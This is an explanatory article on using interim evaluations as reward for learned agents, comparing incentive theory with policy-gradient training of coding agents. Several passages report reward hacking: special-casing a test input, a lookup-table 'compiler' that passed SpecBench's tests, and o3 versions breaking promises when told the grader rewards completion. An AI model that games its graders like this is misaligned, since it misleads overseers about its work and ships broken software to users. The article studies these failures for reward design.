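# Interim evaluations as rewards for learned agents: when sharper signals improve behaviour and when they invite gaming

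## What an interim evaluation is and how it pays a learned agent

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is the agent's reward, and its policy is the learned rule by which it chooses actions. The designer, the person or company that sets the reward rule, often cares about a result that will not be visible until long after training, if ever. The designer then rewards something available sooner, such as a score for each step, a count of tests passed so far, or a reviewer's approval. An interim evaluation is a judgement of this kind, made before anyone knows the final outcome and used as reward. Economists have long studied the same arrangement with employees in the agent's place, and much of their theory of incentives concerns what happens when the employer measures more,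 or measures better.

Suppose a company that sells invoicing software gives a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, a bug report saying that invoices with a discount show the wrong total. The agent has 40 turns, each consisting of an action and whatever output the computer returns. After every fifth turn, an evaluator copies the program and scores the copy. The evaluator runs 50 hidden tests, of which the original program passed 45 and failed 5 because of the bug. A reviewer, who may be a person or another language model, also reads the changes and gives a mark from 0 to 10. The final outcome the company wants is for customers' invoices to be correct over the following months. Even the scores after turn 40 are interim evaluations, because no customer has yet sent an invoice with the repaired program.

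### Why designers settle for early scores

The company cannot train on the final outcome because training produces too many repairs to test on customers. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training coding agents, draws 64 software issues at a time and lets the agent attempt each one eight times. That makes 512 repairs per batch, most of them bad in the early stages. To reward results in use, the company would have to ship all 512 and wait for complaints. Customers would not report every error, because someone whose invoice is wrong by a few cents may not notice.

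Even a test at the end of the run can be late and expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a benchmark of long computer tasks, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models up to three hours per task and estimated an average cost of $48 per attempt. A single final score also gives little guidance about the hours before it. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that reproduces a bug and finds the responsible module but doesn't finish gets the same zero as one that browses unrelated files. Yet according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models are usually rewarded this way, with zero at every intermediate step and one score at the end.

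### What payment means when the worker is a policy

A policy is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters $\theta$. Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The basic policy-gradient update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t} (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from turn $t$ onwards, $b$ is a baseline for comparison and $\alpha$ is a small step size. In words: if a run scored better than the baseline, make the actions in it more probable, and if it scored worse, make them less probable. That is the whole of the payment. Nothing changes hands, and once training stops the policy stays as it is, with no reward at all.

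Xu and colleagues calculate an attempt's credit by subtracting a baseline from its score. The baseline is the average score of the other attempts at the same issue. Suppose the agent attempts the invoice repair four times and passes 90%, 90%, 94% and 100% of the tests. The perfect attempt gets a credit of about +0.087, the 94% attempt about +0.007, and the two others about −0.047 each. Adding the same amount to all four scores would leave these credits unchanged, so a uniformly generous reviewer trains the agent exactly as a uniformly harsh one would.

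Human workers dislike bonuses that depend on chance and want extra pay for bearing the risk, but a learned agent needs no such compensation. Its update is linear in reward, so a coin flip between 0 and 1 changes the policy by the same amount, on average over many runs, as a certain reward of 0.5. Random error in the score still slows learning, because the designer needs more runs before the errors cancel.

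This holds for the basic update but can fail for popular variants, such as those that divide each credit by the spread of scores in the group. Four near-identical repairs with marks of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 then receive the same credits as four repairs with marks of 6, 7, 7 and 8. Yao and colleagues warn that this amplifies judge noise, and their method discards any group in which the judge finds no material difference between the runs.

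Economic models of employment usually require that the worker prefer the job to leaving, and the employer must set pay accordingly. A policy also cannot quit, and it has no outside offer. The closest it comes to leaving is learning to do very little, if doing very little scores well.

### Gaming, and two routes to it

An agent games an interim evaluation when it raises the score through behaviour that does not improve the final outcome. The AI literature calls this reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a stricter formal definition, under which pursuing the measured reward must make the true result worse. But a company that wants a working repair already loses when the score rises and the repair is no better. If a tired reviewer overrates an honest patch, that is an error rather than gaming.

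Suppose the bug report quotes invoice 1047, and one of the five failing tests checks that same invoice. A patch that returns the right total for invoice 1047 without fixing the discount arithmetic would pass that test but leave customers no better off. A trained agent can learn to write such patches.

A policy can learn to special-case a test without any intention to do so. Among hundreds of attempts at the same bug, one contains the special case by chance. It scores slightly above the others, the update makes it more probable, and after enough rounds the habit is established. No step requires the policy to represent the test, the reviewer or reward itself. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes how reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", which is different from giving the agent reward as a goal. Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement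 learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The update equation alone doesn't establish that prediction, because a policy trained with it can develop its own planning procedure, which can take the grader into account.

A capable agent works out what the grader probably checks and aims at it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of the same version on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to complete a task in 87% of cases when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and in 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures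 were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training, at least on this task.

The finished work rarely reveals which route produced it. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. They class it as a deliberate exploit, but a policy with a well-reinforced habit of matching test cases could write the same file. The routes may also be linked. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in a single coding environment, visible hacking appeared only once direct questioning also showed that the model could reason about its evaluator. This correlation does not establish whether the reasoning caused the hacking.

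Estimates of how common gaming is depend heavily on what counts as gaming. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge model to examine 2,300 successful attempts at computer tasks, and it labelled only 17 as reward hacking. In three of those, the agent had restored the corrected file from the project's version history. The check builds on a list of outright tampering, such as editing the tests or copying from the reference solution. Zhao and colleagues instead subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones and call the whole difference reward hacking. For Claude Code, a widely used agent, the difference was 43 to 48 percentage points. But an agent that tried honestly to make the parts of a large program work together, and failed, would show the same gap. This method therefore probably overestimates gaming, while counting only tampering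 probably underestimates it.

### Four ways to sharpen a signal

"Better feedback" can mean at least four separate changes to the score, and they need not come together.

*Precision* is how little random noise the signal carries. If a reviewer might mark the same patch 6 on one day and 8 on another, the company can halve the spread by averaging the marks of four independent reviewers. Precision is hard to isolate in published results. Yao and colleagues scored unfinished runs with a judge model and a weighted checklist. When they compared pairs of runs, the checklist and the final test result agreed on the better run only about 60 to 65% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some arises because the checklist and the tests reward different things. Adjusting only the checklist's weights raised agreement from 66% to 73% on a separate set of pairs, a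 gain that did not come from reducing noise. Despite these imperfect early scores, the agent trained on them did slightly better than one trained on complete runs (51.6% of issues solved against 49.7%), with about half the tokens, the units of text a model processes.

*Resolution* is how many different scores the signal can give. Pass/fail has two, and the share of 50 tests passed has 51. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, argue for finer scores from a trained reward model, on the grounds that test verdicts cannot separate two successes or two failures. On the 30 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark that ask an agent to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program, pass/fail scores averaged 0.221 and partial-credit scores averaged 0.653. The gap shows how much variation among failed runs pass/fail leaves out, though it doesn't show that partial credit is a better reward. If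 all attempts at a bug get the same score, every credit in the update is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, pass/fail produced usable differences in 47.9% of groups of attempts, compared with 75.1% for their finer score.

The invoicing company raises *frequency* when it scores every fifth turn instead of once at the end, or starts at turn 2 instead of turn 5. One benefit is that the designer can tell where a run went wrong. Li and colleagues checked progress every 30 minutes and found 65 runs that finished clearly below an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles where later moves damaged earlier work. With only a final score, these would have looked like ordinary weak runs. Process reward models raise frequency further by grading each step of a piece of reasoning.

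*Coverage* is the share of the designer's aims that the signal responds to. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the aims that designers compress into a single number. The invoicing company's tests respond only to correctness, and only in the cases that somebody thought to write down. Adding a test for an invoice that combines a discount with a foreign currency increases coverage. Adding the reviewer's mark extends coverage to readability but also introduces a good deal of noise.

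### Garbling

Economists and statisticians define exactly when one signal contains more information than another. Suppose half of the agent's repairs work in use. The reviewer gives each repair a low, middle or high mark, and a manager then reduces the mark to a verdict of "fail" if it is low and "pass" otherwise. The entries below are the probabilities of each mark and each verdict, given whether the repair works.

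| The repair | Low mark | Middle mark | High mark | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works in use | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| breaks in use | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The verdict is a garbling of the mark: one can produce it from the mark alone, with no further knowledge of the repair. In general, a signal $Y$ is a garbling of a signal $X$ if there is a fixed rule $m(y \mid x)$, possibly random, such that for every true state $\omega$

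$$P(y \mid \omega) = \sum_x m(y \mid x)\, P(x \mid \omega).$$

The rule $m$ may merge values, as the manager does, or add noise, say by flipping one verdict in ten. It must not depend on $\omega$.

Garbling a signal can make it less useful for decisions. A repair with a high mark works with probability 0.75, and a repair with a "pass" works with probability 0.64. A company that ships only repairs at least 70% likely to work can ship those with high marks, but it could ship none if it saw only the verdicts. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that $X$ serves every decision-maker at least as well as $Y$, whatever the decision and prior beliefs, exactly when $Y$ is a garbling of $X$. In that case $X$ is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Writers on reward design often use "informative" differently. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*,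 treats informative rewards as those that speed the agent's progress towards the best policy, which depends on both the reward and the learner.

Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of signals unranked. A test suite that catches arithmetic errors and a reviewer who catches unreadable code each respond to something the other misses, so neither is a garbling of the other. Splitting a coarse score into finer ones gives a signal that ranks higher in the order, and so does adding earlier scores while keeping the later ones. Wider coverage doesn't always do so. If the company adds 50 security tests and reports their results separately from the old ones, it has more information than before. But if it reports only the share of all 100 tests passed, nobody can recover the old share from the new one, and the wider score need not be more informative.

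The comparison also keeps the probabilities in the table fixed, but training changes them. They describe the repairs the agent writes today. As training reinforces whatever earns a high mark, more of the repairs that break in use may earn one too. Wang and colleagues describe the weak point as a set of different behaviours that all get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, and optimisation tends to move towards whichever is easier to produce.

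### Finer and more frequent, but no wider

Suppose the invoicing company scores the program after every turn and rewards the agent according to the share of tests passed. The agent now receives 40 scores a run, each with 51 possible values. If none of the 50 tests combines a discount with a foreign currency, the scores don't depend on whether that combination works. SpecBench comes close to this situation. Its agents could run the visible tests repeatedly as they worked, and almost all reached nearly full marks on them, but they still fell short on the hidden tests. More rounds of work did not close this gap, and in several settings it grew.

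A fine-grained score can mislead even about things the tests cover, because it depends on how much each test counts. An agent that leaves the invoicing program untouched passes 45 of 50 tests and scores 0.90. An agent that fixes three of the five failing cases but breaks four old ones scores 0.88. Xu and colleagues observed this incentive in training. When the reward was simply the share of tests passed, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for real progress, and 58.3% of all positive credits went to patches that left the share unchanged. Performance collapsed early.

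Pass/fail on the same tests is a garbling of the share, since a repair passes exactly when its share is 100%, so Blackwell's ranking places it below the share as a signal. It worked much better as a reward: the agent trained on it went from solving 26.0% to 34.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software problems. Xu and colleagues then kept the partial credit but gave no weight to tests that every attempt passes and more weight to tests that few attempts pass. That raised the figure to 35.8%, and also scoring intermediate snapshots of the program raised it to 38.3%. They trained each version from a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be luck, but the collapse under the plain share is unlikely to be. All four rewards used the same hidden tests, and the plain share failed because of how it converted the test results into a reward.

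## Why a more informative signal should help, and what that depends on

The plain share of tests passed held more information than pass/fail but still trained a worse agent, because the designer turned it into reward badly. To separate how informative a signal is from how well it is used, economists ask what the signal is worth to an employer who makes the best possible use of it. In their standard setting, the principal-agent model, an employer (the principal) cannot see how hard or carefully a worker (the agent) works, and so ties pay to something that depends on the work. The worker dislikes effort and risk. The employer looks for the cheapest pay rule under which the worker takes the job and finds the effort worthwhile.

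### The informativeness principle

In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979), the employer already pays according to one signal, $x$, and could let pay depend on a second signal, $y$, as well. Holmström proved that doing so is worthwhile exactly when $y$ reveals something about the worker's action that $x$ does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The second signal is worthless if, for every action $a$,

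$$P(x, y \mid a) = g(x \mid a)\, h(y \mid x).$$

The factor $h$ does not contain $a$, so once the employer knows $x$, the action has no further influence on $y$.

With only two actions, careful work ($H$) and careless work ($L$), the condition is easier to check. The likelihood ratio

$$\ell(x,y) = \frac{P(x,y \mid H)}{P(x,y \mid L)}$$

is above 1 when a result is more typical of careful work and below 1 when it is more typical of careless work. The second signal has value if $\ell$ changes with $y$ while $x$ stays the same. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the rule that the cheapest pay $s$ must satisfy if the employer wants careful work:

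$$\frac{1}{u'(s)} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the worker's utility from money and $u'$ its slope. The positive constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ take whatever values make the worker accept the job and prefer careful work. The left side rises with pay, so pay rises with $\ell$. The best rule uses results as a statistician would use evidence, even though the employer has designed the rule to produce careful work and has nothing left to infer when the result comes in. Pay can even be lower for higher output, if the higher output is more typical of a careless worker in good times than of a careful one in bad times.

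Suppose the invoicing company hires a human contractor to repair the discount bug. The contractor gets utility $\sqrt{s}$ from $s$ dollars, careful work takes away 3 more units of utility than careless work, and another job would give 7 units. If the company could watch the work, it would pay a flat \$100, since $\sqrt{100} - 3 = 7$. But it sees only whether the repair passes a hidden test, as 80% of careful repairs and 50% of careless ones do. Its best rule is then to pay \$144 for a pass and \$4 for a failure. Careful work gives the contractor $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 2 - 3 = 7$ units and careless work gives $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 2 = 7$, so the rule is just enough to make care worthwhile. The company pays \$116 on average, and the extra \$16 compensates the contractor for risk.

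Adding a reviewer who is only slightly better than chance, approving 50% of careful repairs and 40% of careless ones independently of the test, changes the rule to $2\sqrt{s} = 20 + 9.6\,(1 - 1/\ell)$.

| Test | Reviewer | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | $\ell$ | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | approves | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | \$153.76 |
| pass | rejects | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | \$125.44 |
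| fail | approves | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | \$27.04 |
| fail | rejects | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | \$0.16 |

The average bill falls to \$114.40, so even this reviewer saves the company \$1.60 per repair. A manager who reads only the test report and approves 90% of passing repairs at random would save nothing. For a repair that passes, $\ell$ is 1.6 whether the manager approves it or not, so tying pay to the manager's verdict would only add risk.

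Holmström's 1979 paper shows that even a very noisy signal does more good than harm, as long as it is free and contains some new information. This is because the employer can attach a very small bonus to it, and people who dislike risk are close to indifferent about very small gambles. But the employer must be free to choose any pay rule. If pay had to be a linear function of the scores, for instance, an informative signal might be useless. The original proof also compares the worker's choice only with slightly more or slightly less effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that also covers workers tempted by a different course of action entirely.

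### Choosing between two signals

The informativeness principle compares one signal with the same signal plus another. A company that can afford tests or a reviewer, but not both, has to compare two separate signals. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, traces how economists have approached this problem. Grossman and Hart showed in 1983 that a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense, never raises the wage bill if the worker's effort doesn't change their attitude to risk. Gjesdal had shown a year earlier that the result can fail without that condition. In his example, the employer has no information, and making the worker's pay partly random leaves both sides better off.

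Kim (1995) ranked some pairs of signals that Blackwell's order cannot. In Kim's ranking, a signal is better if its likelihood ratios are more spread out around the same mean. In the contractor example, more spread lowers the cost of risk. With square-root utility, that cost is 9 (the square of the effort cost) divided by the variance of $1/\ell$ when the contractor works carefully. The variance is 0.5625 with the test alone and 0.625 with the reviewer added, which gives the \$16 and \$14.40 above.

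Some pairs of signals have no fixed ranking even when both report on the same thing. In Xia's example, a firm wants a worker to make a project turn out "right" rather than "left", but it sees only a report. Under signal A, the report is correct 70% of the time. Under signal B, it is blank half the time and otherwise correct 80% of the time. If the worker is indifferent to risk and pay cannot be negative, the firm pays only when the report is "right", at an expected cost of 3.5 under A and 2.67 under B. B is cheaper because its "right" is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4 against 2.33. If the worker is instead risk-averse, with utility $\sqrt{s}$ from pay $s$, the costs are 17.5 under A and 17.8 under B, because B requires a larger bonus that is paid less often. Replacing B's blanks with weak reports that are correct 60% of the time lowers the cost to 15.5, as Blackwell's order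 would predict, since B is a garbling of this third signal.

Xia also finds the exact condition under which one signal costs the employer no more than another for every worker and every task of this kind. This condition is less demanding than Blackwell's, because the employer chooses only one number for each report, the payment, whereas a general decision-maker may have many actions to choose from. A designer who trains an agent with a single reward number is in the same position as the employer. When there are only two possible outcomes, as in the left-right example, the two conditions are equivalent.

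### The designer can always garble it back

There is a shorter argument for sharper signals, which needs no assumptions about workers. Suppose the invoicing company has been training its agent on pass/fail and now gets access to the share of tests passed. It can convert each share back into pass or fail and apply the old reward rule. The agent then faces the same rewards for the same behaviour as before, and training goes the same way. In general, let $Y$ be a garbling of $X$ through the rule $m(y \mid x)$, and let $r(y)$ be any reward rule for $Y$. A designer who sees $X$ can use the rule

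$$r'(x) = \sum_y m(y \mid x)\, r(y),$$

which gives every behaviour the same expected reward as $r$ did, with no more noise and often less. Since every rule for the blurred signal has a counterpart for the sharp one, the best rule for the sharp signal is at least as good.

The argument applies to the designer but not necessarily to the agent. Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023), in *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, let the worker choose what the employer will see. Suppose a successful task is worth 1 to the employer. The task always succeeds if the worker makes an effort, which costs the worker 0.1, and succeeds half the time otherwise. If the employer sees the result, a wage of 0.2 for success is enough to induce effort, and the employer keeps 0.8. If the worker can first choose a report that also reads "success" after 60% of failures, the wage has to rise to 0.5. The employer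 then keeps 0.5, and the worker's gain after the cost of effort rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The less informative report benefits the worker at the employer's expense, even though the employer responds with the best available pay rule.

The conclusion that a sharper signal cannot hurt the designer rests on four premises.

1. *The designer commits to the reward rule.* Garbling back means ignoring part of what one has seen, so the designer has to fix the rule in advance and keep to it. This fails when reward follows the evaluator's current opinion of the agent, and Mahzoon and colleagues cite work by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) in which more informative signals of this kind do not necessarily strengthen incentives.

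2. *The designer chooses the rule well for the true goal.* The argument compares the best rule for one signal with the best rule for the other. This fails when a designer feeds a finer score directly into training, as happened with the plain share of tests passed.

3. *The signal stays as informative about behaviour the agent has not yet tried.* If the old signal can be computed from the new one, as pass/fail can from the share, the designer can recover it for any behaviour at all. But a designer who replaces one reviewer with another is relying on how the two marked past repairs, and a new reward rule built on the sharper marks relies on that record too. This fails when training produces a new kind of patch, such as a special case for invoice 1047, that earns the marks of a good repair.

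4. *The signal does not itself change what the agent knows.* The designer can ignore a score, but cannot make the agent forget having seen it. This fails when the agent adapts to its own scores, much as a salesperson who has already met this month's target, in an example from Holmström's lecture, holds further sales back for next month.

### Risk for a worker, variance for a learner

How much of this applies to learned agents depends on why noise is costly. For a human worker the reason is risk. In the simplest model in Holmström's lecture, the employer sees effort plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and pays a fixed sum plus a fraction $\alpha$ of what it sees. The best fraction is

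$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $c''$ is how fast the cost of additional effort climbs. If $r$ and $c''$ are both 1, raising the variance from 1 to 4 cuts the best fraction from 0.5 to 0.2. A noisier measure therefore calls for a weaker incentive.

The basic policy-gradient update corresponds to $r = 0$, and then $\alpha^*$ is 1 however noisy the measure. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk. The employer can in effect rent the business to the worker, who pays a fixed fee, keeps everything the business earns, and so has the right incentives without being monitored. The equivalent in training is to reward the final outcome. If the invoicing company could see the final outcome of every repair and do unlimited training runs, it would need no interim evaluations.

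Xia has a related result for workers who are indifferent to risk and whose pay has no upper or lower limit. For them, any signal that can induce an action can do so at no greater cost than if the employer saw the action directly. The designer of a learned agent can therefore correct for a known error rate. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time about whether a repair works. A reward of 1.75 for "works" and −0.75 for "broken" gives working repairs an expected reward of 1 and broken ones 0. These averages match the rewards of 1 and 0 that a perfect reviewer would give, but individual rewards vary widely around them.

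With a limited number of runs, that variation matters. The designer estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, from a batch of runs, and noisy scores make the estimate vary from batch to batch. Take a policy with a single parameter that makes a careful repair with probability $p$ and a careless one otherwise. Careful repairs score $\Delta$ higher on average, and the evaluator adds random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaged over $N$ runs, the gradient estimate has mean $p(1-p)\Delta$, and the evaluator's errors give it a variance of $p(1-p)\sigma^2/N$. For the mean to be $k$ times as large as the typical error, the designer needs

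$$N = \frac{k^2 \sigma^2}{p(1-p)\Delta^2}$$

runs. If $p$ is 0.5, careful repairs score one mark higher, the reviewer's marks have a standard deviation of 2, and the designer wants $k = 2$, that comes to 64 runs. A reviewer with half the spread brings it down to 16. The formula leaves out the variation that comes from the policy's own random choices, which would remain even if the evaluator made no errors.

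Variance makes an imprecise score harder to use as a reward, much as risk makes an imprecise performance measure harder to use in setting pay, and the same remedies help. Employers compare workers in the same market so that pay doesn't depend on whether the market was good, and Xu and colleagues' baseline likewise keeps an easy issue from earning a coding agent extra credit. Adding a noisy evaluator can also help, but only with the right weight. Suppose two independent evaluators measure the same quality, with error variances of 1 and 9. Averaging their scores equally gives a variance of 2.5, which is worse than using the better evaluator alone. Weighting them 90 to 10 gives 0.9, which is slightly better. Holmström's caveat about restricted pay rules applies here too, since a designer who insists on equal weights can make the reward noisier by adding an informative score.

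The comparison between learned agents and workers does not hold for the strength of the incentive. Doubling every reward doubles both the useful part of the gradient and the error in it, so $N$ stays the same. Random noise is therefore no reason to weaken an agent's reward, though it is a reason to weaken a worker's bonus. In Mahzoon and colleagues' example, the employer overpays because wages cannot go below zero. A learned agent does not create this problem, because rewards can be negative and a baseline equal to the average score cancels any constant added to all of them. Variance does require the designer to do more training runs, but only until training ends, whereas a worker wants compensation for risk in every pay period.

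Workers and learned agents differ most when checks are rare and penalties are heavy. In theory, an employer who can observe a worker's action perfectly needs to check only very occasionally, if the penalty is large enough. A worker who has read the contract takes the penalty into account without ever having incurred it. The basic update responds only to rewards that have occurred. Suppose a designer checks one run in a thousand for special-cased tests and applies a penalty of 1,000 when it finds one. The expected penalty for cheating is 1 per run, the same as if the designer checked every run and applied a penalty of 1. But in a batch of 512 runs, there would be no check at all about 60% of the time, and in the other batches one or two penalties of 1,000 would outweigh all the other rewards. An agent that can reason about its grader might respond to the threat as the worker does, if it learned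 of it.

### Information that arrives halfway

In most of these models, the employer pays the worker once, at the end. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) adds an intermediate state that both sides can see. The worker chooses one action that leads to this state, then another that leads to the final outcome. The employer earns money only from the outcome. Workers are indifferent to risk and payments cannot be negative, so any gain from the early information comes from spending less on bonuses or getting better work, not from reducing risk.

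In Zhang and Fang's first example, a teacher who values a working program at 5 asks a student to write it. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing the mid-term presentation. Without early effort, the student always fails it. A student who passes always succeeds in the end. One who fails succeeds 10% of the time, or 80% with further effort that costs 2. If the teacher can reward only final success, the best bonus is about 2.22 and the teacher's expected profit is 2.53. With a bonus of 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for final success, the profit rises to 2.659. A bonus of exactly 2 for passing and nothing for final success would raise it to 2.75 if, as Zhang and Fang assume, an indifferent student chooses what the teacher prefers. The informativeness principle explains the gain. Passing is better evidence of early effort than final success is, because a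 student who makes no effort never passes but still succeeds 10% of the time.

The employer can also use the early information to cancel the work. In a second example, success is worth 10, and effort at the start costs 8 and almost always produces good progress. Under the best contract that pays only for success, the worker skips the early effort and attempts a late rescue that works 60% of the time, and the employer earns 1.2. If the employer instead pays 8.2 for success and cancels the job whenever progress is bad, the worker makes the early effort, and the employer earns about 1.78.

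Zhang and Fang then work out when early information adds nothing. If every final outcome can be reached through only one intermediate state, the outcome already reveals that state, and neither halfway payments nor cancellation can raise profit. If there is only one possible first action, halfway payments are again useless because there is no early choice to influence. Cancellation can still help a great deal, because it stops work that has gone badly through bad luck. Halfway payments help most when each first action leads to its own intermediate state, so that the state fully reveals the choice. They construct cases in which profit is higher by a factor that grows with the number of first actions multiplied by the number of final ones. Neither type of contract is always better, because cancelling a job also gives up whatever it might still have earned.

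The savings on bonuses don't carry over to training an agent, because the designer doesn't pay for reward. But a score at the halfway point still gives better evidence about early actions, because it can credit them before later luck obscures their effect. The designer can also save computation by stopping a hopeless run. Both uses depend on what can be learned from the halfway state. The teacher's bonus works in the example because nobody can pass the presentation without the early effort. If a student could pass with a polished demonstration and no working program, they would get the bonus without that effort.

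## How finely should the evaluator score?

The teacher in the last example gives a bonus for passing the presentation, so all students who fail are treated alike, whether their program nearly worked or they never started it. A mark out of 100 would separate them. This matters a great deal for a learned agent, because the most common training methods use only the differences between scores. But a mark out of 100 also separates students whose programs are equally good, perhaps because one speaks more fluently, and training reinforces those differences too.

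### Learning from differences within a group

Many designers train language models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. Like Xu and colleagues' method, it compares attempts at the same task, but it also divides each credit by the spread of the group's scores. If $G$ answers to a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the credit for answer $i$, called its advantage, is

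$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Older methods needed a second network to predict the baseline, often one about as large as the model itself. As Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains, the group mean costs nothing extra, because the designer is generating many answers to each question anyway.

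If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the usual convention of setting every advantage in the group to zero.

Pass/fail scoring often gives every attempt in a group the same score, so the agent learns nothing from that group. Suppose the invoicing agent attempts a bug in groups of eight and repairs it 1% of the time. All eight attempts fail with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. In a batch of 64 such bugs, the agent learns nothing from roughly 59 of the groups. In a group with one success, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time produces all-pass groups equally often. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical scores.

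Verma saw an extreme case when training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. In about 70% of the training steps, the logged reward was zero and the loss was exactly zero. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48 and that the model was learning from them.

A finer score lets the agent learn even when every attempt fails, as long as some attempts come closer to success than others. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, using language models as judges. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings measured, but they produced the better-trained model in only 10 of 16 comparisons. They won seven of the eight comparisons in which the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but only three of the other eight. A finer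 scale apparently helps only if the judge's extra distinctions reflect real differences in quality.

### Accurate scores that lie too close together

An evaluator can have thousands of possible scores and still give nearly the same one to everything the agent writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow in this case, no matter how accurate the scores are. They measure the spread with *reward variance*, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers.

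This reward variance is different from the variance of an evaluator's random errors, and it has the opposite effect. Both appear in the previous section's formula for the number of runs a designer needs, $N = k^2\sigma^2 / (p(1-p)\Delta^2)$. The variance of the evaluator's errors is $\sigma^2$. The denominator, $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, is the reward variance, excluding those errors, of a policy that makes careful repairs with probability $p$ and careless ones otherwise.

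Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance slows training even if the designer could calculate the gradient without error. Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the average reward rises by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing $V$ a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. It holds because the gradient shrinks with $V$, and the higher derivatives shrink too, which prevents the gradient from recovering quickly.

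Most benchmarks of reward models measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues constructed such a model and showed that it can make training arbitrarily slow. They also constructed one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives a high score to a single good answer. This model trains the policy quickly, as long as the policy already writes the good answer now and then. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy. A reward model that singles out answer A is useful for a policy that sometimes writes A, but not for one that almost never does. They proved these results for a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each complete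 answer.

The researchers used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement so that they could calculate the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of data, and made another by compressing the true scores without changing their order. They then used each of these, and the true reward, to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The figures below cover the two extremes of the five weaker models, along with the compressed scores and the true reward. Accuracy is measured on pairs of the policy's own answers.

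| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| reward model trained on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| true reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| true reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94, though all these correlations come from a handful of reward models.

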